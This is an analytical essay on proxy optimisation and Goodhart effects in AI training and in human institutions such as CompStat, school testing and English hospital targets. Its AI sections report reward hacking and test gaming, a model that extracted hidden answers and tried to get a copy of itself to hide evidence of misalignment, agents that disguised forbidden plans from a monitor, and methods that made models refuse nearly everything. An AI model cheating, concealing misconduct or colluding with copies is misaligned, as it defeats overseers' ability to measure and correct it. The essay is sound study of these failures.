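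In the experiments, the highest true reward that each proxy could deliver rose roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well and would allow somewhat faster growth. In the early part of Christiano's scenario, people notice problems with their proxies and correct them. If these results carry over, each further improvement of that kind needs far more human judgement than the last. Whether they do is very uncertain, because a model again stood in for the humans.

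True reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the top answer does no harm. The paper also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who showed that true reward can keep improving, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour it favours.

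Training without a separate reward model doesn't by itself avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on people's choices.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a particularly bad case, a model trained to answer legal questions. On 320 questions kept out of training, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum. A client who couldn't check the law would probably have thought the model had improved.

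### Sudden falls as capability grows

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied four things that can help an AI system optimize a proxy: the amount of training, the size of the system, the precision of its actions, and the quality of the information it received. They wrote nine flawed proxies for tasks in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and in an Atari game. Most of the proxies were strongly correlated with the true goal. As the systems became more capable, performance on the true goal fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

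In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten the average commute, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller models learned to merge a car from a slip road onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models kept the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed went up because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to make room, but the average commute got much longer because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

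The nine proxies are a rough test of the claim that leaving a consideration out is worse than giving it the wrong weight. Four included the right considerations with the wrong weights, and true reward fell for one of them. The other five replaced a consideration, omitted one, or measured one in only part of the system, and true reward fell for four of them. These results fit the models in the previous section, but nine cases are too few to be conclusive.

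Pan and colleagues also had to decide what counted as the true goal. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy covered health and the economy but omitted political cost. A larger model imposed restrictions before the public could see much illness, and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions might cause unrest, but someone less concerned about unrest could reasonably call it good policy.

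The sudden falls weaken the case for Neth's advice to pursue a proxy until things seem to get worse and then stop. People who watch a smooth trend get no warning of a sudden fall, so they can only react afterwards. That may be good enough in a simulation because they can restart it, which they can't do with a society.

Later experiments give a more mixed picture of the effect of capability. Gao and colleagues had already found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *SpecBench* (2026) tests AI agents that write software to a specification and can see only some of the tests. Nearly all of them do very well on the visible tests. Stronger models have a smaller gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest still have one. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026),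 the rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing the task, fell from 25.5% in a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9% in one with 32 billion, using the better of two reward designs.

One likely reason for the difference is that a software specification describes what people want, and a stronger model understands that description better. Pan and colleagues' traffic controller had only its score, so greater ability could only make it better at raising that score. This explanation implies that capable AI systems would do less damage when pursuing a proxy if they also had, and used, a description of its purpose. That partly supports Rohin Shah's hope that better AI would help with goals that are hard to measure. But *SpecBench* also notes that the incentive to satisfy only the tests remains even with better models.

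How much a system hacks also depends heavily on its earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that learned first from examples containing some hacking and then through reinforcement learning. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models ended up hacking more than 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, stayed near zero. Some models abandoned correct solutions they could already produce. In a different test environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found hacking rates of 45% to 50% in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of about that size. The same model family can therefore look safe in one experiment and not in another, so a low hacking rate on a single task is weak evidence of how a system would behave elsewhere.

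Larger reward models aren't reliably harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with up to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a sound answer and one designed to exploit the scoring. Depending on the model, they scored the sound answer higher in an average of 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

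The companies and politicians Christiano describes compete with each other as they pursue their proxies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated such competition on a small scale. Language models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, compared two messages at a time and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models that wrote the messages on the winning ones and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

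The table gives the results for training with comments. Each row shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, and what percentage of its messages another AI model, GPT-4o, judged harmful before and after training.

| Task and model | Contests won | False or misleading claims | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | Not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | Not measured |
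| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist rhetoric, 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist rhetoric, 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harmful behaviour, 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour, 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more readers and spread less disinformation. In one sales example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

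The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which make the trade-off look worse than it does in the table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is a change from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs some results that shouldn't be paired. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from two different training methods, and the election figures combine one model's gain with the other model's harms.

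Small increases in false claims could still matter, because they remain after competition cancels out the gains from this kind of training. A trained model wins more than half its contests only while its rivals remain untrained. Once every seller has done the same training, each wins about half again, and customers hear more false claims than before. Any seller who then went back to the honest version would lose sales.

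Real markets also have corrections that the experiment lacks. Nobody in the simulation receives the watch case, finds that it isn't silicone, and leaves a bad review or asks for a refund. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether buyers ended up worse off. Finding out whether reviews, courts and regulators correct for the extra deception would take a study of a whole market over several years.

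The experiment may also miss other harms, because El and Zou looked for dishonesty only in the tasks they had trained the models to do. They cite Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated tasks. Results for single systems also may not hold for groups. The AI developer Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do.

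### When cheating spoils the measurement

In all these experiments, researchers could tell good performance from a good score because they had a second measure they trusted. Telling the two apart is getting harder with the most capable systems. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had this difficulty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

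The time horizon therefore depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A customer who checked only whether the tests passed could have credited the model with more than 20 times the ability estimated by METR's usual method. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

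METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which could have taught it to hide its intentions, and its monitoring had caught several incidents. METR expects that worse tendencies would have shown up too. It would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

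This resembles the middle of Christiano's story, when officials keep removing the tricks they can see. Detected cheating could fall because the model is more honest or because it hides its cheating better, and METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish the two.

### Training that keeps the loss small

The simplest way for developers to make a proxy last longer is to replace it regularly. Gao and colleagues calculated that if people split reinforcement learning into k rounds and trained a new reward model for each, the final gold score would rise by βd log k. At the distance where a single round peaks, ten rounds would give about 3.3 times the gain of one. This assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first, which is optimistic. The survey of reward hacking describes diminishing gains from each retraining.

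Proxies also work better when they learn from richer feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares a proxy trained on a more expert AI model's full written comments with one trained only on its scores. The score-only proxy failed within 200 training steps in every round, even after an update had realigned it with the expert. The proxy trained on comments held up much better. Part of the trouble with proxies may therefore come from reducing a judgement to a single number, which people can avoid when they have time to explain their reasoning.

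*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the most substantial evidence for optimism. Earlier that year, in *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton had used an AI agent to reduce a few safety failures in language models, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, extended the idea to ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, and concealing uncertainty.

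For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small open model. They shared their results and built on each other's methods to raise a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and tested the best methods with Petri, a tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

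The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In this case, AI systems that optimised hard for a measurable target also achieved much of what people wanted.

The design of the target seems to have mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks not used in the optimisation, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). A similar test with jailbreaks also produced large gains on the chosen benchmark and almost none elsewhere. Some of the highest-scoring methods in that test made the model refuse nearly everything,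 and only a separate check on harmless requests ruled them out.

Even with several benchmarks, the last gains in benchmark scores may add little to true performance. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception on Petri, where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method did no better, at 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 2.1. True performance seems to level off here rather than fall, but Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure and don't claim to have settled the question.

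The ten winning methods may also have reduced the AI systems' abilities. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These drops passed the check on general abilities because it had too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed other abilities that they didn't measure.

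The agents had advantages in the comparison with human researchers. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could test and improve their methods, while the humans had to submit a plan and leave it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best favours attempts that did well by luck. According to Anthropic's summary, automated methods for deception closed 85% of the gap on average and human proposals closed 20%, yet the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and automated results as a direct comparison.

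The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent had just retrained the same model to get a better score by chance, and in others, an agent had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

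They also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. If weaker systems can do this reliably for stronger ones, people might keep correcting AI for longer than Christiano expected. But the agents optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% is itself a proxy score.

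All of this depends on a failure that somebody can already measure, and on getting the result quickly. Training a small model with one of the agents' methods took about half an hour, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. They expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI system works for days at a time. Testing for those failures would take much longer, and safety could improve more slowly than ability. If people gradually lost their understanding of how their own city was run, decades might pass before anyone had a result to train on.

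## Organisations run by numerical targets

Police forces, universities, schools and hospitals have worked to numerical targets for decades, long enough for effects to appear that would be too slow to show up in a half-hour training run. People kept some control over all of them, as they do early in Christiano's scenario. Clarke suggested two comparisons. He thought that CompStat, the New York police's system for managing by crime figures, might have left cities less safe than they would have been without it. He saw the pressure on academics to publish as somewhat harmful but plausibly worth having. These were quick illustrations, and he didn't estimate what would have happened without the targets, as economists have done for schools and hospitals.

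### CompStat in New York

The New York Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. Computers mapped reported crimes, and senior officers questioned precinct commanders about the figures at regular meetings. The officers concentrated on index crime, a standard American list of serious offences. Good figures helped commanders get promoted, while commanders with bad figures could be humiliated in front of their peers or lose their command.

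Clarke, drawing on a podcast, reports that New York's crime rate was officially down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that it was down only about 40%. But the 80% figure covers roughly two decades. The NYPD claimed that index crime had dropped 79.67% since 1990. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, asked retired officers whether they were confident in a fall of that size, and 58.2% said no, but the paper contains no estimate of 40%.

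A true fall of 40% would also require a large amount of unrecorded crime. Suppose the police recorded every crime in 1990 and now record 20 for every 100 they recorded then. If crime has really fallen by 40%, there are now 60 crimes for every 100 in 1990, and the police are leaving out two in every three. If they left out half, crime would have fallen by 60%, and if they left out a quarter, by 73%.

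Homicides and car thefts are very hard to leave out of crime statistics, because bodies turn up and car owners need a police report to claim on their insurance. According to a defence of CompStat quoted by The Society Pages, homicides fell about 76% between 1993 and 2009, from 1,951 to 471, and car thefts fell 90%. Grand larceny fell only about 55%, although officers can downgrade it by recording a lower value for the stolen goods. If downgrading had produced most of the decline in recorded crime, grand larceny should have fallen the most.

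The criminologist Franklin Zimring checked police counts against death records and insurance data and concluded that New York's fall in crime was real. The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* notes that claims of systematic manipulation seem at odds with his research. According to a Rutgers review of *The Crime Numbers Game*, Eterno and Silverman's book about CompStat, the two critics also agree that serious crime fell very substantially and question only by how much.

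Assaults give the most reason to doubt the police figures. New York's emergency rooms recorded 25,181 visits for assault in 1999 and 47,779 in 2006, a rise of 90%, while the NYPD reported a substantial fall in assaults. Eterno and colleagues think this raises serious questions about manipulation. But the hospital counts were probably incomplete in 1999, because they include only 224 visits for gun assaults, fewer than the city's murders that year. Better recording could therefore explain part of the rise.

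There is good evidence that manipulation happened and that it got worse. The survey drew on 1,770 retired officers, whom Eterno and colleagues divided by when they left:

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
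| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

Nearly a third of the officers who retired before CompStat knew of altered reports, so CompStat didn't start the practice. The jump in the last column may partly reflect the survey's design. Officers who retired after 1993 answered only about the years since 1994, so the middle group had at most eight years to draw on and the last group had up to eighteen. The percentages are also shares of officers, not of crimes, and some of what the officers knew could have been second-hand. Still, the officers who felt the most pressure to downgrade crimes were the most likely to know of altered reports, whatever their rank, sex or education.

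Eterno and colleagues suggest that CompStat was very productive at first and turned into a numbers game as further reductions in crime became harder to achieve. One retired officer wrote that it "started out as a good thing and went bad". This looks like the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models, although nobody has a trusted "gold" score for New York.

Reported crime kept falling after the leaders accused of manipulation had left. An article from the Manhattan Institute argues that this is evidence against the accusation, because a decline that depended on false figures should have stopped when Bratton returned as commissioner in 2014. But the decline could also have continued if later commanders kept manipulating the figures. FlowingData quotes the podcast *Reply All* on commanders who won promotion by not recording crimes and left their successors with the lower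 numbers. A successor who recorded crime honestly would have reported what looked like a crime wave.

Crime fell in many American cities in the 1990s, so CompStat can't account for the whole decline. In Statecraft's *How to Beat Crime in New York City*, the criminologist Peter Moskos gives much of the credit to the city's leaders. Route Fifty's *More Police, Managed More Effectively, Really Can Reduce Crime* (2015) reports a Brennan Center for Justice estimate that data-driven police management reduced crime by about 10% on average across cities. New York recorded more than 500,000 index felonies in 1990, according to Gothamist's *NYPD head count doesn't correlate to crime rates, data suggests*, so a 10% reduction from that level would be over 50,000 a year. However, the estimate relies on recorded crime, so some of the reduction may reflect crimes that went unrecorded.

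The department also counted what its officers did. An exhibit in the lawsuit *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al* describes enormous pressure on all ranks to write summonses, and Clarke mentions officers who raised their activity figures by targeting people of the same race and age as known offenders. Officers recorded about 686,000 street stops in 2011 and about 23,000 in 2015, after a federal judge had found the city's practice unconstitutional. Serious crime had not risen, so most of the earlier stops had apparently added little to anyone's safety.

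On this evidence, CompStat probably reduced serious crime in New York somewhat, but it also led to many more needless stops and ignored victims. Whether that was worth it depends on how one weighs a prevented robbery against a humiliating search. Clarke's suggestion that the city became less safe goes beyond the evidence.

### Publish or perish

Universities want researchers to discover true and important things, but they often base jobs and promotions on the number of papers and citations and the prestige of journals. A surprising positive result is easier to publish than a careful failure, so researchers have a reason to keep searching their data until they find one.

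In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 studies. Of the original results, 97% were statistically significant, compared with only 36% of the repeats. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of publication by comparing ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but its size suggests that a great many negative results normally go unreported.

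These figures show that the published record is less reliable than it looks, but whether science would be better if universities stopped counting publications depends on what they would do instead. Committees that judged by reputation, for example, might favour well-connected people. Clarke likewise says that much important work continues and that no clearly better system is available.

Australia provides a rough test, because in the 1990s it began to fund universities partly according to how many papers they published. Linda Butler (2003) found that output rose, especially in low-impact journals, and her study became a standard warning about such schemes. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) re-examined the case and found that the impact of Australian research had also risen. Clarke's tentative conclusion that there was a net gain is reasonable, but nobody has measured the gain.

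### Test scores in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every American state to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to penalise schools that fell short. Some states already had similar rules, so Dee and Jacob (2011) could compare them with states where the rules were new, using scores from a national test that had no consequences for schools. By 2007 the new rules had raised nine- and ten-year-olds' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They had no detectable effect on reading scores.

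Chicago had introduced its own high-stakes tests a few years earlier. Jacob (2005) found that scores on these tests rose sharply, but that younger pupils did no better on a state exam that had no stakes. Teachers spent less time on science and social studies and placed more children in special education. Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious patterns of answers and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

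Test scores matter mainly for what they predict about pupils' later lives. Deming and colleagues (2016) followed Texas pupils from the 1990s to the age of 25. When a high school was in danger of the lowest official rating, its pupils' scores rose. Years later, those pupils were more likely to have a degree, and they earned about 1% more. When a school was trying to reach one of the higher ratings, pupils gained nothing overall, and the weakest ended up with less education and much lower earnings. These schools had classified more low-scoring pupils as having special needs, which kept their results out of the rating.

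Within one state, the same target helped some children and damaged the prospects of others. A school with many failing pupils had to teach them, while a school just short of a better rating could reach it by excluding a few.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2000 the English government set maximum waiting times for hospital treatment, published each hospital's results, and threatened to dismiss managers who missed the targets. Critics called this "targets and terror". Scotland had much the same health service but didn't adopt the policy, so economists could compare the two. Propper and colleagues (2010) found that waits in England fell because of the targets. They found no sign of harm in less closely monitored parts of care or in patients' health when they left hospital.

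Emergency departments had a separate four-hour target, which has stronger evidence of benefit than most proxies. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) estimated its effects from the large number of patients who left just before the limit. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors ordered more treatment and admitted more people to expensive hospital beds. But deaths among affected patients fell by 14%, apparently because they got treatment sooner.

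Hospitals still gamed the targets. Bevan and Hood (2006) describe ambulances that waited outside with patients on board because the four-hour limit was counted only from when patients entered the hospital. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and a senior doctor told Parliament that at least 25 people had lost some of their sight as a result. Harm of this kind is easy to miss in a national average.

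### Paying for one task out of several

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a target can help in one place and do damage in another. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Suppose there are two tasks, and the employer can measure the first accurately and the second not at all. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is then

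$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes when the worker puts more effort into the measured one, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Random error in the measure would make the best bonus smaller still.

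Let B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus, α, is 1. If they compete for the worker's attention and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If work on the first task makes the second easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the best bonus rises to 1.5. When the unmeasured task is valuable enough, α can be negative, which means the employer should discourage the measured work.

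The four-hour target is an example of the favourable case, because prompt treatment is part of good treatment. In Chicago, by contrast, practice for the test took time away from science.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered a worker who will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and divide it between tasks however the employer wants. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even if the worker is happy to take risks. One of their examples was performance pay for teachers, which could lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

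The advice to weaken incentives when something important can't be measured depends on people making an effort without a bonus. A school that abolishes bonuses, for example, still has teachers who want their pupils to learn.

### What kept the damage down

That willingness to do the job properly probably prevented more harm than any formal safeguard. English doctors could have met the four-hour limit by sending sick people home, but they treated patients faster and admitted more of them. Even in CompStat's worst years, 44.5% of the retired officers knew of no altered reports. But pressure can weaken such standards. One officer told Eterno and colleagues that it had driven "otherwise ethical men" to falsify figures on major crimes.

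It also helped that the English health budget was growing quickly when the waiting-time targets came in, because hospitals could shorten waits without taking as much from other patients. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, competition for resources causes the harm, and growth eases that competition as long as the system doesn't take everything.

Some insiders spoke up when standards slipped. This American Life's *Is That a Tape Recorder in Your Pocket* recounts how Adrian Schoolcraft, a police officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded his colleagues and supervisors for 17 months. The tapes captured supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come back to the station. This closely resembles the longer crime-reporting form in Donald Hobson's comment on Christiano's post, except that officials ordered the practice instead of quickly noticing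 and stopping it.

Soon after Schoolcraft gave his evidence to investigators, his superiors had him committed to a psychiatric hospital against his will, according to a press report quoted in Improving Police's *The Great Manipulation* (2012). The department's own investigation later confirmed his allegations, but the department kept the findings secret until a reporter obtained them.

Running an organisation by targets is safer when someone outside it also measures its results. Police in New South Wales adopted a system modelled on CompStat in 1998. A few years later, their deputy commissioner resigned after announcing that crime was falling when the state's independent statistics bureau said it was rising (Eterno, 2010). In England, unusually high death rates and a campaign by bereaved relatives exposed terrible care at Stafford Hospital, where managers had been concentrating on finances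 and targets. New York had no equivalent of the Australian bureau. When the chairman of the city's police corruption commission asked to see crime reports, the NYPD refused, the mayor backed the NYPD, and the chairman resigned.

Surveys of victims can fill some of the gap, since most victims of minor crime never contact the police. Victims reported about 30% of property crimes nationally in 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Crime is falling, officials say*. But a survey of people who say they were robbed can't easily show what an officer did with their reports.

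Voters can replace whoever sets the targets. In 2013, New York elected a mayor who had campaigned against the street stops, and he brought Bratton back to run the police. A survey the next spring found that 41% of Black residents and 31% of Hispanic residents had a somewhat or very negative view of the police. Leadership for Networked World's *A Time for New Measures* describes the "CompStat 2.0" reforms that followed. Elections had also contributed to the problem, because two mayors in a row had built their reputations on falling crime.

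Targets can also change what people think they want, which weakens all these correctives. In *The Aims of Public Policy Address* (2013), Bueno de Mesquita describes a researcher who had found that children did better in foster care than in abusive homes, and that the benefit justified the cost. A critic objected that he had left out what abusive parents would pay to keep their children. The researcher conceded that, without the figure, he couldn't say whether removing the children was good policy, though he could have replied that it shouldn't count. Bueno de Mesquita worries about analysts who let whatever is easy to count decide what is good. He still wants to use numbers, because they make claims precise enough to challenge, as the statistics bureau did in New South Wales.

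### Which of these would survive in institutions run by AI?

Independent measures look the easiest to keep. AI could make them cheaper, for example by interviewing a random sample of residents every week or reading every crime report for signs of downgrading. John Maxwell, commenting on *What failure looks like*, suggested that machine learning could try out many measurements and find the ones that hold up best. Chen and colleagues' experiments support this, since targets built from several benchmarks worked much better than a single one. The measures would have to stay outside the control of the systems they check. The bureau in New South Wales was useful because the police couldn't alter its figures. Similarly, interviews would be unreliable if a police AI could influence residents' answers.

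Spare resources would be harder to protect. A hospital that competes with more efficient rivals can't leave much of its staff's time unmeasured, and an AI system can fill every idle minute with work that counts towards the target.

Whistleblowing depends on at least one insider who objects and has a way to tell someone. New York's police force has tens of thousands of officers, and their consciences differ. If copies of one AI model did the same work, training that removed the model's reluctance to falsify reports would affect every copy. However, the copies' records might be easier to search than people's memories if someone outside the department had access to them.

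Clarke also argued that people can usually see into human institutions well enough to catch those who tamper with a measure, as eventually happened with CompStat, while machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to examine than human brains, so replacing individual workers with AI needn't make much difference. He thought a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand, but he expected AI to be replacing individual workers at the point when people could still prevent failure. Another commenter, Ofer, doubted Shah's claim even for individual workers. He thought it was easier to understand why a newspaper editor had put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm had shown someone a post, especially as one can question the editor.

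People can now question AI systems too, which supports Shah's side, but the answers are useful only if they are true. OpenAI took care not to teach GPT-5.6 Sol to hide its intentions. A firm under pressure to show clean records might not take the same care.

Professional standards are the most important corrective and the most uncertain. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can weaken a bonus and rely on the worker's own sense of the job, but a system trained from scratch on a score has no such sense. Language models are better placed because they first learn from human writing, which has many examples of people doing their jobs well. Meta's Llama models have a mixed record on cheating, which suggests that good habits can survive training on a flawed score, but not reliably.

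Tobias Baumann drew on this long human record in a comment objecting to Christiano's *What failure looks like*. He called the problems it describes "perennial issues" that might become better or worse with advanced AI, and thought it hard to predict which. He added that people can usually keep organisations' pursuit of influence in check to some degree. In reply, Christiano blamed current machine learning's dependence on scores, and thought that getting past it would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

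The cases support Baumann's account of the past. Waiting-time targets saved lives, school tests taught some children more mathematics, and even CompStat probably prevented some crime. They are weaker evidence that the future will be similar, because in each case the targets covered only part of the work and people with their own standards did the rest. A hospital run by AI could get the same results only if its systems looked after patients when nobody was measuring, and Christiano's scenario begins with the failure to build such systems.

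## Algorithms and AI agents already in use

English doctors and American teachers did much work that their targets didn't measure. Some similar decisions now depend on software trained to predict or raise one number, which takes no account of the rest of the job. The best measurement of the harm this can cause comes from American health care.

### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. They can't afford this for everyone, so they use algorithms to pick out the patients who need it most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these commercial algorithms, using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The researchers had the algorithm's input data, its scores, and the quantity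 its developer had trained it to predict, which outsiders rarely get to see for commercial software.

That quantity was the next year's medical costs. Health records contain no entry for future need, but sick people usually cost more. The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The hospital automatically flagged everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

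Obermeyer and colleagues then ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the flagged group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used information about how ill patients turned out to be, which a real algorithm wouldn't have, so the rise doesn't show the effect of correcting the algorithm, although people often quote it that way. The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the same data with different targets, which gives a more realistic comparison. The table describes the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

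| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A lottery for the same number of places would have reached about 3% of the chronic conditions. Choosing patients by predicted cost reached 10.5%, and choosing them by predicted illness reached 14.8%, so the cost proxy achieved roughly 64% of the better target's improvement over a lottery. This is a fairly good result for a proxy, and if a lottery was the alternative, it is an ideal loss without an actual one in Neth's terms. But the loss fell heavily on Black patients, whose share of the places would have nearly doubled with the better target.

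Doctors could have made up for this, since they had the final decision on most patients and the hospital prompted them to consider anyone above the 55th percentile, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The expected share was 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the sickest by predicted illness within the same score bands. Professional judgement protected patients from the worst effects of England's waiting-time targets but did little here, perhaps because no single doctor could see the pattern.

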